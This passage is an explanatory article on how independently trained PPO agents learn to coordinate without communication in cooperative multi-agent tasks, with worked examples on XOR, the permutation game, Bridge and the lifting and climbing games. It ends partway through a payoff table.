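# Independent PPO agents: how separately trained policies learn to coordinate on multi-step tasks without communication

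## Independent PPO agents and what they do not share

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, act in a shared world and learn by trial and error. An independent learner is an agent that learns from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method for training a single agent. Independent PPO agents are independent learners that each train with PPO at the same time.

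Two such agents might be placed in a simulated room with some loose objects on the floor and a machine against one wall. Two of the objects turn into a new one when they touch, and the machine accepts only the new one. Neither agent's input shows which two objects combine. Each agent sees the patch of floor around it, can walk, turn and grasp, and has no way to send the other a message. When the new object reaches the machine, both agents receive a reward of 1, regardless of which one carried it. An untrained pair may run for the same object, or each may pick up one of the right two and stand with it at opposite ends of the room. A well-trained pair would search different corners and bring the right two objects together. In *Emergence of Collective Open-Ended Exploration from Decentralized Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Bornemann, Nisioti and colleagues (2023) trained two PPO agents on chains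 of tasks much like this one.

### The task in symbols

The standard model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from nine parts. For the room with the machine they are these:

- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, two in this case.
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states. A state $s$ fixes where everything is and who holds what.
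- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, a_2)$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the team reward, a single number that goes to every agent: 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise.
- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can have, and $O$ gives their probabilities.
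- $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps in an episode, which is one attempt from a fresh start, and $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) is the discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Agent $i$ never has access to $s$. It has a history $h_i$ of its own past actions and observations, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. Since nothing passes between the agents while they choose, the policy of the team is simply a product, $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, and the aim is to make the expected discounted reward as large as possible:

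$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

An agent that acts only on its current view has no record of the right object it passed a minute ago. Amato notes that policies without memory can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the agent's history. Working systems approximate this history. Bornemann and colleagues gave each agent a recurrent layer, which carries a summary forward from step to step. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, gave each agent its last four observations on most of their tasks.

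Dec-POMDPs are very hard to solve exactly. An agent with two actions and two possible observations has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies over three steps, so a pair has 16,384 combinations. With four steps, the pair has more than a billion. Instead of enumerating these combinations, gradient methods like PPO start from random behaviour and improve it gradually, so the pair's final policies can depend a good deal on its initial ones.

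### How PPO updates a single agent

A PPO agent has a policy network, with parameters $\theta$, and a value network, or critic, with parameters $\phi$. The two may be branches of one larger network. The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. The critic outputs $V(h_t)$, a prediction of that return assuming the agent keeps behaving as it does now. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return from the policy's usual behaviour. Training should make actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

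Nobody knows the true advantage, so PPO estimates it. The building block is the one-step surprise

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

Suppose the critic puts a value of 0.40 on standing next to the right object and 0.60 on holding it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the grasp yields $\delta = 0 + 0.99 \times 0.60 - 0.40 = 0.194$. The agent gets credit for the grasp although no reward has arrived. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up these surprises with shrinking weights:

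$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the next step, so it varies little but is wrong if the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$, the formula reduces to the return the agent received minus $V(h_t)$. This estimate does not depend on the critic being accurate, but it is noisy because everything that happens later in the episode affects it.

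With the settings Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic's prediction error fifty steps after an action enters that action's advantage at under 5 per cent of its size. In a task with several stages, an agent may pick up the first object much more than fifty steps before delivery. Most of the credit for early moves therefore has to come through the critic, and the early steps of a long chain get almost no training signal until the critic has learned that holding an object is valuable.

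The advantage then goes into the clipped objective, which is the distinctive part of PPO. The agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, the "old" one, and makes several rounds of small changes to $\theta$ on that same batch. PPO tracks how far the new policy has moved with a probability ratio,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

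and maximises the average over the batch of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. A common choice is $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the old policy grasped an object with probability 0.20 and the new one does so with probability 0.30, a ratio of 1.5. If the advantage was $+1$, the unclipped and clipped terms are 1.5 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. Raising the probability further would leave the minimum at 1.2, so this sample contributes no gradient. If the advantage was $-1$, the terms are $-1.5$ and $-1.2$, and the minimum is the unclipped $-1.5$, so the gradient still lowers the probability of the grasp. PPO therefore stops reinforcing a good action once its probability has risen by a fifth. It still lowers the probability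 of a bad action that has become more likely, and stops only once the ratio falls to 0.8.

A ratio can reach 1.5 with the clip at 0.2 because the clip doesn't bound the ratio itself. According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), it only limits the incentive to move the ratio outside the range. The same weights produce the probabilities for many situations, so a change that suits one situation can also shift the probabilities in others. The clip still makes a large difference. The 2017 paper by Schulman and colleagues reports results on seven simulated single-agent robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $-0.39$ with no limit on the update.

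Two more terms complete the objective. One trains the critic by penalising the squared error of its predictions. The other, an entropy bonus, slightly rewards randomness in the policy so that the agent keeps exploring. After a few passes over the batch, the agent collects a new one with the updated policy and repeats the process.

### The same update for agent $i$

With several agents, each one simply gets a copy of this machinery. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), a study of teams with mixed abilities, gives agent $i$ its own policy parameters $\theta_i$, its own critic parameters $\phi_i$ and the objective

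$$L_i(\theta_i) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big)\Big],$$

where agent $i$'s own policy supplies the ratio and its own critic supplies the advantage. The partner's parameters, observations and actions appear nowhere in the formula. They have an effect only through the data, because they helped to decide which rewards and observations agent $i$ received.

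Part of this omission does no harm. The team's policy is a product of the agents' policies, so its logarithm is a sum, and the partner's term vanishes when we differentiate with respect to $\theta_i$ because it does not contain $\theta_i$. Amato credits Peshkin and colleagues with a theorem from 2000: if all agents receive the same reward and learn at the same time from the same episodes, their separate gradient steps add up to exactly the step that a central learner would take on the joint objective. This is a strong defence of independent learning, but it guarantees only a local optimum. A pair in which one agent does all the carrying and the other keeps out of its way might well be one.

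The gradient does leave out the partner's own update. Agent $i$'s advantages come from episodes with the partner's old policy, which will have changed by the next episode. Suppose each of two agents took its half of some joint action with probability 0.5, so the joint action had probability 0.25. If both raise their half to 0.6, each stays within a clip range of 0.2, but the joint action's probability rises by 44 per cent, to 0.36. With four agents, the same individual changes would more than double it. Clipping each agent separately therefore restrains the team less as the team grows. Peshkin's theorem does not help here because it concerns plain gradient steps. The gradient of PPO's objective matches the plain gradient at the start of an update, when every ratio is 1, but PPO then takes further steps on the same batch.

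The theorem also assumes, as Amato points out for methods of this kind, that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same episodes. If they don't, the methods lose their guarantees, though they may still work. Agents that share nothing else therefore usually still update at the same time.

### What agents can share

"Independent" can mean several things, because there are several things that agents might share and a designer can decide each one separately.

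Of the things independent PPO agents do not share, policy weights probably matter most. Under parameter sharing, a single network acts for every agent and learns from all their experience, so anything learned from one agent's experience is immediately available to the rest. The agents can still behave differently because they receive different observations. Designers often also add an agent ID, a number in the input that lets the network treat agent 1 differently from agent 2. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this practice as standard. Whether to share critic weights is a separate choice. *Quantum Frog* (2026), a study of a cooperative game for two frogs, trains two policy networks that share no weights and one critic for both.

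Agents can share critic inputs without sharing critic weights. An agent needs its critic only during training, so the critic can use any information available in the simulator, including the partner's observations or the whole state. A critic with such inputs is called centralised. It lets the partner's observations affect agent $i$'s advantage, and therefore the agent's policy, even though the policy never receives them as input. It is unclear whether this helps. According to Amato, centralised and local critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions. In practice, local critics become outdated as the partner changes, while centralised critics tend to make policy updates noisier.

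Rewards can be common, private or a mix of the two. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* uses an individual reward for each agent. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) divides a trading desk between one agent that quotes prices and another that manages risk, and blends each agent's own reward with the profit of the whole desk.

Agents can also pool experience. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) all the agents use one network and one store of past steps, with an ID to tell them apart, despite the word "independent" in the title. (The method there is deep Q-learning, which learns the values of actions directly, and not PPO.)

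Agents can also get information about each other during play. A message channel puts a signal chosen by one agent into another agent's input. Agents may also observe one another directly, which papers mention less often. In one stage of *Quantum Frog*, each frog has its own network, memory and reward, so the two share no weights, but both observe the complete state of the game, including each other's position.

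### IPPO, MAPPO and separate networks

In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent's policy and critic take only that agent's own observations as input. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a centralised critic. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) distinguishes the two by critic inputs alone, so agents may or may not share weights under either name. "Separate networks" means that each agent has its own policy and critic parameters and updates them only from its own experience. Papers usually call this "no parameter sharing".

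Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who named IPPO, share actor and critic weights across all agents, while Bornemann and colleagues give each agent its own.

| Set-up | Policy weights | Critic weights | Critic input | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | shared | shared | own observations | team |
| MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | shared, except in one task | shared, except in one task | more than own observations | team |
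| MAPPO without parameter sharing, Yu and colleagues | separate | separate | more than own observations | team |
| Separate PPO networks, Bornemann and colleagues | separate | separate | own view, last action, last reward | team |

The literature is inconsistent about what IPPO agents share. Amato counts IPPO with shared weights as a form of centralised training, because agents learning online in different places could not maintain one network. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon prices in the power sector, uses the name IPPO for agents that each have their own actor and critic. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) is the most careful, calling the weight-sharing variant IPPO-PS. Bornemann and colleagues liken their unshared design to the 2020 paper and describe that paper as training agents "without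 any centralized information sharing", which does not match the 2020 paper's method section.

IPPO's reputation comes from good results in simulated StarCraft battles, where the agents shared weights. When Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO without weight sharing, its win rate fell on all ten of the StarCraft maps they list. The IPPO results are therefore weak evidence that the method works for agents with separate networks.

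Agents with separate networks can still affect each other. Bornemann and colleagues write that "no information is shared" between their agents during training. This is true of weights and of stored experience, but the agents share a reward in the episodes they play together. Once either agent completes a subtask, both receive a reward at every remaining step. Each network also takes its own previous reward as an input, so when one agent succeeds out of sight of the other, the other's input changes on the next step. Nobody designed this as a message, but it indicates that a subtask is done. An agent may also see objects that the other has moved or combined. More exactly, then, the agents exchange no parameters, experience, critic inputs or messages, but they receive a common reward and act in the same rooms. Any coordination they achieve is implicit, in that it has to come from learned habits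 and from what each agent can observe.

Learning under these conditions is harder than learning alone. Non-stationarity means that the world seems to change from one agent's viewpoint because its partner is also learning, so an action that earned a reward early in training may fail later in the same room. Credit assignment is the problem of working out whose action, and which earlier step, produced a shared reward. Symmetry breaking is the process by which two agents that start out similar come to take different roles without being assigned them. For example, one goes for the first object and the other for the second.

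## Two agents, two jobs: how separate policies divide work

The smallest task that calls for a division of labour has two agents, two jobs and a single step. Each agent picks a job without seeing the other's choice. If the jobs differ, both agents receive a reward of 1, and if they match, both receive 0. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) study this task in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as the XOR game, named after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The only question it keeps from the room with the machine is who goes for which object. The agents have nothing to look at or remember, and they are interchangeable, so the task favours neither assignment of jobs.

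### How a chance difference grows into roles

Let $p$ be the probability that agent 1 picks job one, and $q$ the probability that agent 2 does. The pair succeeds if agent 1 takes job one and agent 2 takes job two, or the reverse, so the expected reward is

$$J = p(1-q) + q(1-p),$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 1 - 2q, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 1 - 2p.$$

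Agent 1's derivative depends only on what agent 2 does. If agent 2 picks job one more than half the time, the derivative is negative and agent 1 shifts towards job two. Agent 1 doesn't need to know $q$ to make this shift, because its advantage estimates reflect how often each job is rewarded. With $q = 0.6$, agent 1 earns a reward in 40 per cent of its attempts at job one and 60 per cent of its attempts at job two.

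Suppose the agents start at $(p, q) = (0.55, 0.50)$ and both update at the same moment with a step size of 0.5:

| Updates | $p$ | $q$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.820 |

In the first update only agent 2 moves, because agent 1 picks job one slightly more often than job two. Agent 2's move makes job one slightly better for agent 1, which then shifts towards it, and so on. The gap between $p$ and $q$ doubles with each update. The fifth would push both probabilities past their limits, so they stop at 1 and 0, and the pair earns the full reward from then on. Agent 1 was no better suited to job one than agent 2, and swapping their starting values would have swapped their roles.

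The difference between the agents matters here, not which job each favours at first. From $(0.80, 0.70)$, where both usually pick job one, a single update leads to $(0.60, 0.40)$. Both agents become less likely to pick job one, but agent 2's probability falls further because agent 1 picks that job more often. For a general step size $\eta$, each update multiplies the gap $p - q$ by $1 + 2\eta$ and the crowding $p + q - 1$ by $1 - 2\eta$. With small steps, the crowding shrinks while the gap grows.

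At exactly $(0.5, 0.5)$ both derivatives are zero, and agents that followed them exactly would stay there. The point is a saddle: the reward rises if the two probabilities move in opposite directions and falls if they move in the same direction. Real learners leave it easily because they estimate the derivative from a batch of attempts. If agent 2 happens to pick job two in six of ten attempts, job one will look better to agent 1. Networks with separate random starting weights are also unlikely to start exactly at this point. Fu and colleagues use known results on how stochastic gradient methods escape saddle points to argue that separate policies can learn an optimal division in this game.

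Their argument is about plain policy gradients. The last update in the table raises $p$ from 0.70 to 0.90, a ratio of 1.29, but PPO's clipping removes the incentive to raise $p$ further once the ratio reaches 1.2. PPO would probably make the same change over several batches.

PPO's entropy bonus, by contrast, can stop roles from forming. The bonus pulls each agent's action probabilities back towards 0.5. If its weight is $\beta$, the gap near the tie grows at a rate proportional to $2 - 4\beta$, so it grows only when $\beta$ is below 0.5. Above that weight, both agents end up choosing at random. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for policies that store separate action probabilities for every history. Every Dec-POMDP has a finite entropy weight above which gradient ascent, in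 the limit of very small steps, leads to the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy treats interchangeable options alike, so it cannot assign roles by choosing arbitrarily between them.

Typical settings are far below the threshold for XOR. Fu and colleagues, for example, used 0.01 for their separate networks. But the threshold shrinks with the reward. If a successful division earned a reward of 0.02 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 0.01, unless the implementation rescales rewards or advantages.

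### Why a shared policy stops at one half

If both agents share one network that receives no agent ID, then $p = q$ and the expected reward becomes $2p(1-p)$. Its maximum is 0.5, at $p = 0.5$, and longer training or a larger network can't raise it. Separate policies succeed because the gap between $p$ and $q$ grows, which weight sharing prevents.

A shared policy can do even worse at test time. Researchers often evaluate a trained policy greedily, with each agent taking its most probable action. Two copies of one policy then pick the same job every time and earn nothing. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, report that their IPPO baseline on XOR had a success rate of 0.5 when the agents sampled their actions and 0 when they acted greedily. They attribute the failure to the shared policy, and the algebra supports this explanation,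 so the result is not evidence against PPO agents with separate networks.

An agent ID removes the bound, though training may still fail to find two different roles.

### More agents and more jobs

The permutation game of Fu and colleagues extends XOR to $n$ agents and $n$ jobs. The team earns 1 if every job has exactly one agent and 0 otherwise. There are $n^n$ combinations of choices, and $n!$ of them succeed, so agents that choose at random succeed with probability

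$$\frac{n!}{n^n}.$$

If there are as many jobs as agents and each agent independently picks a job uniformly at random, the chance that they all pick different jobs is 50 per cent for two agents, 22 per cent for three, 9 per cent for four and under 4 per cent for five.

Besides facing rare rewards, agents in the larger game can get stuck in a division of jobs that none of them can repair alone. In XOR, either agent can repair a collision by switching jobs. But if four agents have settled into two pairs, with one pair on job one and the other on job two, any single switch still leaves a job empty, and the reward stays at 0. If the policies have already become deterministic, the gradient is zero as well. The agents therefore have to keep some randomness until a good division has begun to form.

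Separate policies nevertheless solved the four-agent game. Fu and colleagues trained them with three random seeds, and each time the policies settled on a single combination of choices. In 1,000 evaluation episodes, one trained team used only one of the 24 successful divisions of work.

### Bridge: the same choice spread over time

Bridge, a grid world from the same paper, turns the XOR choice into a sequence of moves. Two agents start at opposite corners, and each must cross a narrow bridge to reach the other's starting point. A cell holds only one agent and the agents cannot swap places, so one has to wait or step aside while the other crosses. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. If both enter the bridge, they block each other and keep accumulating penalties.

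The agents' inputs don't show which agent is which. Each receives its own position, its goal and its partner's position, in a form that looks the same from either side of the bridge. Fu and colleagues compared several methods over three seeds. Agents with separate actors and critics scored $-0.48$, the best possible result, in every run. A shared network did equally well with an agent ID but scored $-0.64$ without one.

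The separate networks in this comparison may have had centralised critics, since the code came from the MAPPO project. This should make little difference in Bridge, because both agents see both positions anyway.

Sharing a network reduces the reward less in Bridge than in XOR, where the same limitation halves it, probably because agents in Bridge can try again. If two copies of one policy face each other across the bridge and sample their moves, one will eventually advance while the other waits. Their positions and inputs then differ, so the same network can move one agent across and keep the other back. Agents with separate networks instead learn a fixed order during training. In the runs that Fu and colleagues illustrate, the same agent always crosses first.

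The paper also tested QMIX and QPLEX, which learn a value for the team's joint action by combining a separate value for each agent's own action. They did much worse, scoring $-1.18$ and $-1.48$ respectively, with large differences between seeds. Both methods require that the agents' individually best actions together make up the best joint action. XOR breaks this requirement because, if both divisions are optimal, each job is a best action for each agent, so two agents on the same job would also have to count as optimal. A policy gradient only has to move towards one division, so it doesn't have to represent both.

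### When actions must differ and when they must match

Separate networks have an advantage in all the games so far because the agents must act differently. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tests both this requirement and the opposite one, that agents act alike. Its Specialisation game has $n$ agents and $n$ actions. Each agent earns $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of agents, itself included, that chose its action. An agent therefore earns 1 if no other agent chose its action, and two agents that choose the same action still earn 0.5 each, unlike in XOR. In the Synchronisation game, each agent earns $1/(n-k+1)$, which reaches 1 only when all agents choose the same action.

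The agents play each game for ten steps per episode and see everyone's previous actions. The experiment compares separate networks, one shared network, and one shared network with an agent ID, over ten seeds. All of them learn with REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method than PPO. REINFORCE has no clipping and, in its basic form, no critic. Training lasts 10,000 steps.

The last column of the table gives the expected reward of agents that choose uniformly at random. Under the payoff rules, this is $1-(1-1/n)^n$ for Specialisation and $(1-n^{-n})/(n-1)$ for Synchronisation.

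| Game | Agents | Separate | Shared | Shared with agent ID | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Specialisation | 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Specialisation | 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Synchronisation | 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
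| Synchronisation | 8 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The random-choice column shows that, with sixteen agents, separate networks do no better than chance in either game. When actions must match, they score 0.07 against the shared network's 1.00. In Specialisation, where actions must differ, they score 0.64 against 0.06, because random choices already spread out fairly well and the shared network does worse than chance.

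The Specialisation score is the average reward. It equals the fraction of actions that at least one agent chose, because the rewards of agents who share an action add up to 1. Sixteen separate networks covered about ten of the sixteen actions, as random choice would. The shared network covered only one, or about two when it was given an agent ID.

Only the smaller teams show separate networks learning to specialise. Two agents scored 0.88 against 0.75 for chance, and four agents scored 0.74 against 0.68. The short training may partly explain the drop towards chance in larger teams, but non-stationarity probably contributes too, since each agent in the largest team looks for a free action while fifteen others do the same.

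The disadvantage of separate networks is clearer in synchronisation tasks. When agents share a network that becomes deterministic, their actions match automatically, whichever action it settles on. Separate networks each have to learn the same arbitrary choice, and the payoff provides little guidance. If four of sixteen agents agree, each of the four earns 0.08, and even with fifteen in agreement each earns only 0.5. Many real tasks require agents to differ in some ways and match in others. Two agents that search different corners of a room may both need to walk and grasp, and separate networks have to learn those skills twice. Fu and colleagues' comparison on StarCraft and football tasks has mixed results for much the same reason.

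### Independent PPO on Dispersion

Tessera and colleagues tested PPO itself in Dispersion, a simulated two-dimensional world where four agents collect four pieces of food. The agents do best when each goes for a different piece. Each agent has its own reward, which falls as time passes. Over ten seeds, IPPO agents with separate networks converged to the optimal behaviour within 20 million steps, while those with shared weights struggled. The same gap appeared with MAPPO, so a centralised critic did not make up for a shared policy. The MAPPO agents with shared weights were still short of the optimum after 40 million steps, twice the original training.

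This is better evidence for independent PPO than the REINFORCE table, because the agents have to move through space over many steps and the separate networks succeed outright. However, the individual rewards make the problem easier. An agent that reaches a piece of food second gets no team reward for its partner's success, so it learns from its own experience to go elsewhere.

Agents with different goals can still share a network successfully. In Navigation, a related task where each agent walks to an assigned target, IPPO with shared weights performed as well as separate networks for teams of two and four, even when every agent had a different target. Tessera and colleagues suggest that Navigation's frequent feedback explains this, since agents earn reward for getting closer to their targets as well as for reaching them. The agents' inputs also include the targets.

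### Gradient conflict

A shared network with an agent ID can represent any division of labour, but in the Specialisation game it filled only about two of sixteen jobs. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to gradient conflict. Each agent's experience yields its own gradient for the shared weights, and if two agents need different actions in the same situation, changes that help one can undo those that help the other.

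A small example shows where the conflict sits. Suppose a network computes the score of job one for agent $i$ as

$$z_i = w \cdot o + v_i,$$

where $o$ is an observation that both agents share, $w$ holds the weights on it and $v_i$ is a weight that only agent $i$'s ID switches on. Agent 1 should raise its score and agent 2 should lower its own. On the ID weights they do not interfere, because each agent changes a different one. On $w$, however, agent 1's gradient points along $o$ and agent 2's points exactly the opposite way. If the two gradients have equal strength, the cosine of the angle between them, over all the weights, is

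$$-\frac{|o|^2}{|o|^2 + 1}.$$

A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point in the same direction, 0 that they don't affect each other, and $-1$ that they point in opposite directions. The cosine is 0 without an observation, $-0.67$ when $|o|^2 = 2$, and closer to $-1$ for larger observations.

Tessera and colleagues ran this comparison on real networks. In the Specialisation game, a shared network given both the observation and the ID had negative cosines between the agents' gradients. Removing the observation and leaving only the ID raised the cosines to nearly zero and improved the score at every team size. In the one-shot version of the game, where there are no previous actions to observe, networks with an ID came close to the optimum. Agents would not normally do better with less information, so this is fairly good evidence that mixing the two inputs hurts performance.

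Most tasks need observations, so leaving them out is not a general solution. *HyperMARL* instead uses a second network that takes only the agent's identity and outputs the weights of that agent's policy. On Dispersion, this method performed as well as separate networks. When Tessera and colleagues also fed the observation into the second network, performance fell again.

A lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the problem either. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) placed ten agents among coloured landmarks. Each agent had to reach the landmark of its own colour, but could not see what its own colour was. They trained the agents with A2C, which is related to PPO but has no clipping. The network with an agent ID did sharply worse with as few as three colours, and it still failed when they enlarged it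 in proportion to the number of colours.

Tessera and colleagues' results on a similar task suggest that the performance gap between the ID network and separate networks depends on the number of roles rather than the number of agents. With thirty agents in three groups, the ID network scored $-430$ and separate networks scored $-415$, with overlapping uncertainty. When the thirty agents were in five equal groups, the ID network scored $-835$ and separate networks scored $-403$.

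Separate networks cannot have this conflict, because no weight receives gradients from two agents. The agents can still interfere with each other through the task, as the two pairs stuck in the permutation game do.

### One division of labour at a time

Separate policies can settle on either division in XOR, but they cannot switch between the two at random without sometimes colliding. To use each division half the time, each agent would have to pick each job half the time. Since the agents choose independently, each of the four combinations would then come up in a quarter of the attempts, and half of the attempts would end in a collision. More generally, collisions disappear only if $pq = 0$ and $(1-p)(1-q) = 0$. The only solutions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so independent policies that never collide in this game must be deterministic.

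*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a study of agents that find paths around one another, describes the same limit for agents that imitate an expert team and calls it the decentralized factorization gap. The gap exists whenever one agent's correct action carries information about another's. In the even mixture of the two XOR divisions, each agent's job has one bit of uncertainty, and the pair of jobs also has only one bit, because either job determines the other. If the agents choose independently, the pair has two bits, and better training cannot remove the extra bit.

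For agents that only need to maximise a team reward, this costs nothing. Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a random signal visible to all agents allows exactly the mixtures of product policies. The expected reward of a mixture is an average over its ingredients, and an average can't exceed the best of them. A team that always uses the same good division loses nothing by never using another. (Entangled quantum particles are an exception. They allow correlations that no ordinary shared signal can produce, and Gardiner and colleagues used them to improve on the best shared-signal strategy in a queueing problem where each agent has private information.)

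Randomising between divisions matters when the team has another aim, such as sharing a tiring job fairly or being unpredictable to an opponent. It also matters for agents that learn from recordings of teams that divided the work in different ways. Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) study this last case in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, using networks trained on recorded data rather than PPO. For XOR, they give both agents the same random bit. If the bit is 0, agent 1 takes the first job and agent 2 the second, and if it is 1, they swap. The agents never take the same job, even though they exchange no observations, actions or messages. A signal of $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ bits is enough to choose among $K$ divisions, so five bits would cover all 24 in the four-agent permutation game.

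The shared bit works only because the two agents respond to it differently. Two copies of one network would read the same bit and still pick jobs with the same probabilities, so identical agents need random numbers that differ between them. Patil and colleagues have each agent draw a number at every step and broadcast it. The network ignores teammates with lower numbers than the agent's own, so the ranking gives identical networks different inputs. With PPO, a team reward and a common critic, this method raised the success rate of a shared policy from 0.5 to 1.0 on XOR, and it also solved the game with three agents and three jobs. Ordinary random noise inside the network, without the ranking, left the rate at 0.5.

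The broadcast is a message, even though it contains nothing about the task, so these agents don't qualify as learning without communication. They also still had difficulty finding any reward. With five agents, training failed to converge even when the researchers added intermediate rewards.

In tasks with space and time, agents often receive different inputs, unlike in XOR. When Patil and colleagues removed the ranking in a foraging task where food reappeared at random places, performance hardly changed, because agents in different positions already had different inputs. A random starting layout can also serve as a shared signal if both agents see it. In the room with the machine, each agent could go for the object nearest to it, and the division of work would vary between episodes without any message. This requires each agent to see enough of the layout to tell which object its partner will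 take.

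## An object that needs two carriers: when lone attempts are punished

Suppose two agents stand at an object that is too heavy for one agent, and each decides whether to lift without seeing the other's choice. The team earns 1 if both lift and 0 if neither does. If exactly one lifts, the object slips and the team loses $c$. Unlike in XOR, the agents have to do the same thing.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 lift. The expected reward is

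$$J = pq - c\,[\,p(1-q) + q(1-p)\,],$$

and agent 1's derivative is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = q(1+2c) - c.$$

Training therefore reinforces lifting only if the partner lifts with probability above $c/(1+2c)$. With $c = 2$, the threshold is 0.4. If the partner lifts with probability 0.1, agent 1 gets a gradient of $0.1 \times 5 - 2 = -1.5$ and learns not to lift. Its partner then has even less reason to lift. Both lifting probabilities fall to 0, and neither agent can reverse this by itself, because a lone lift incurs a penalty of 2.

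Differences between the agents shrink in this task, whereas in XOR a small difference grew into roles. The outcome depends on how much the agents lift in total. If they adjust $p$ and $q$ directly in small steps, a pair with $c = 2$ learns to lift when $p + q$ starts above 0.8 and gives up when it starts below.

The threshold approaches one half as $c$ grows but never reaches it. Two untrained agents that choose evenly between lifting and not lifting will therefore learn to lift however large the penalty is, because the derivative at $q = 0.5$ is 0.5 for every $c$. They may not learn to lift if they have more than two actions. An agent that picks evenly among $n$ actions lifts with probability $1/n$, which is below the threshold whenever $c > 1/(n-2)$. The penalty must exceed the reward for this to happen with three actions, but only a quarter of the reward with six. *Mitigating Relative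 Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a three-action game with payoffs of 3, $-6$ and 0, which is the lifting task with $c = 2$ and all payoffs tripled. Random partners in that game choose the good action a third of the time, which is below the threshold of two fifths.

Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. Each agent judges an action by its average result given the partner's current behaviour, so a safe, mediocre action can look better than the agent's half of the best joint action.

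### The climbing and penalty games

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives the standard examples. In its climbing game, each agent has three actions and both receive the payoff in the table. The averages assume a partner that chooses at random.

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | a | b | c | Agent 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | $-30$ | 0 | $-6.3$ |
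| b | $-30$ | 7 | 6 | $-5.7$ |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
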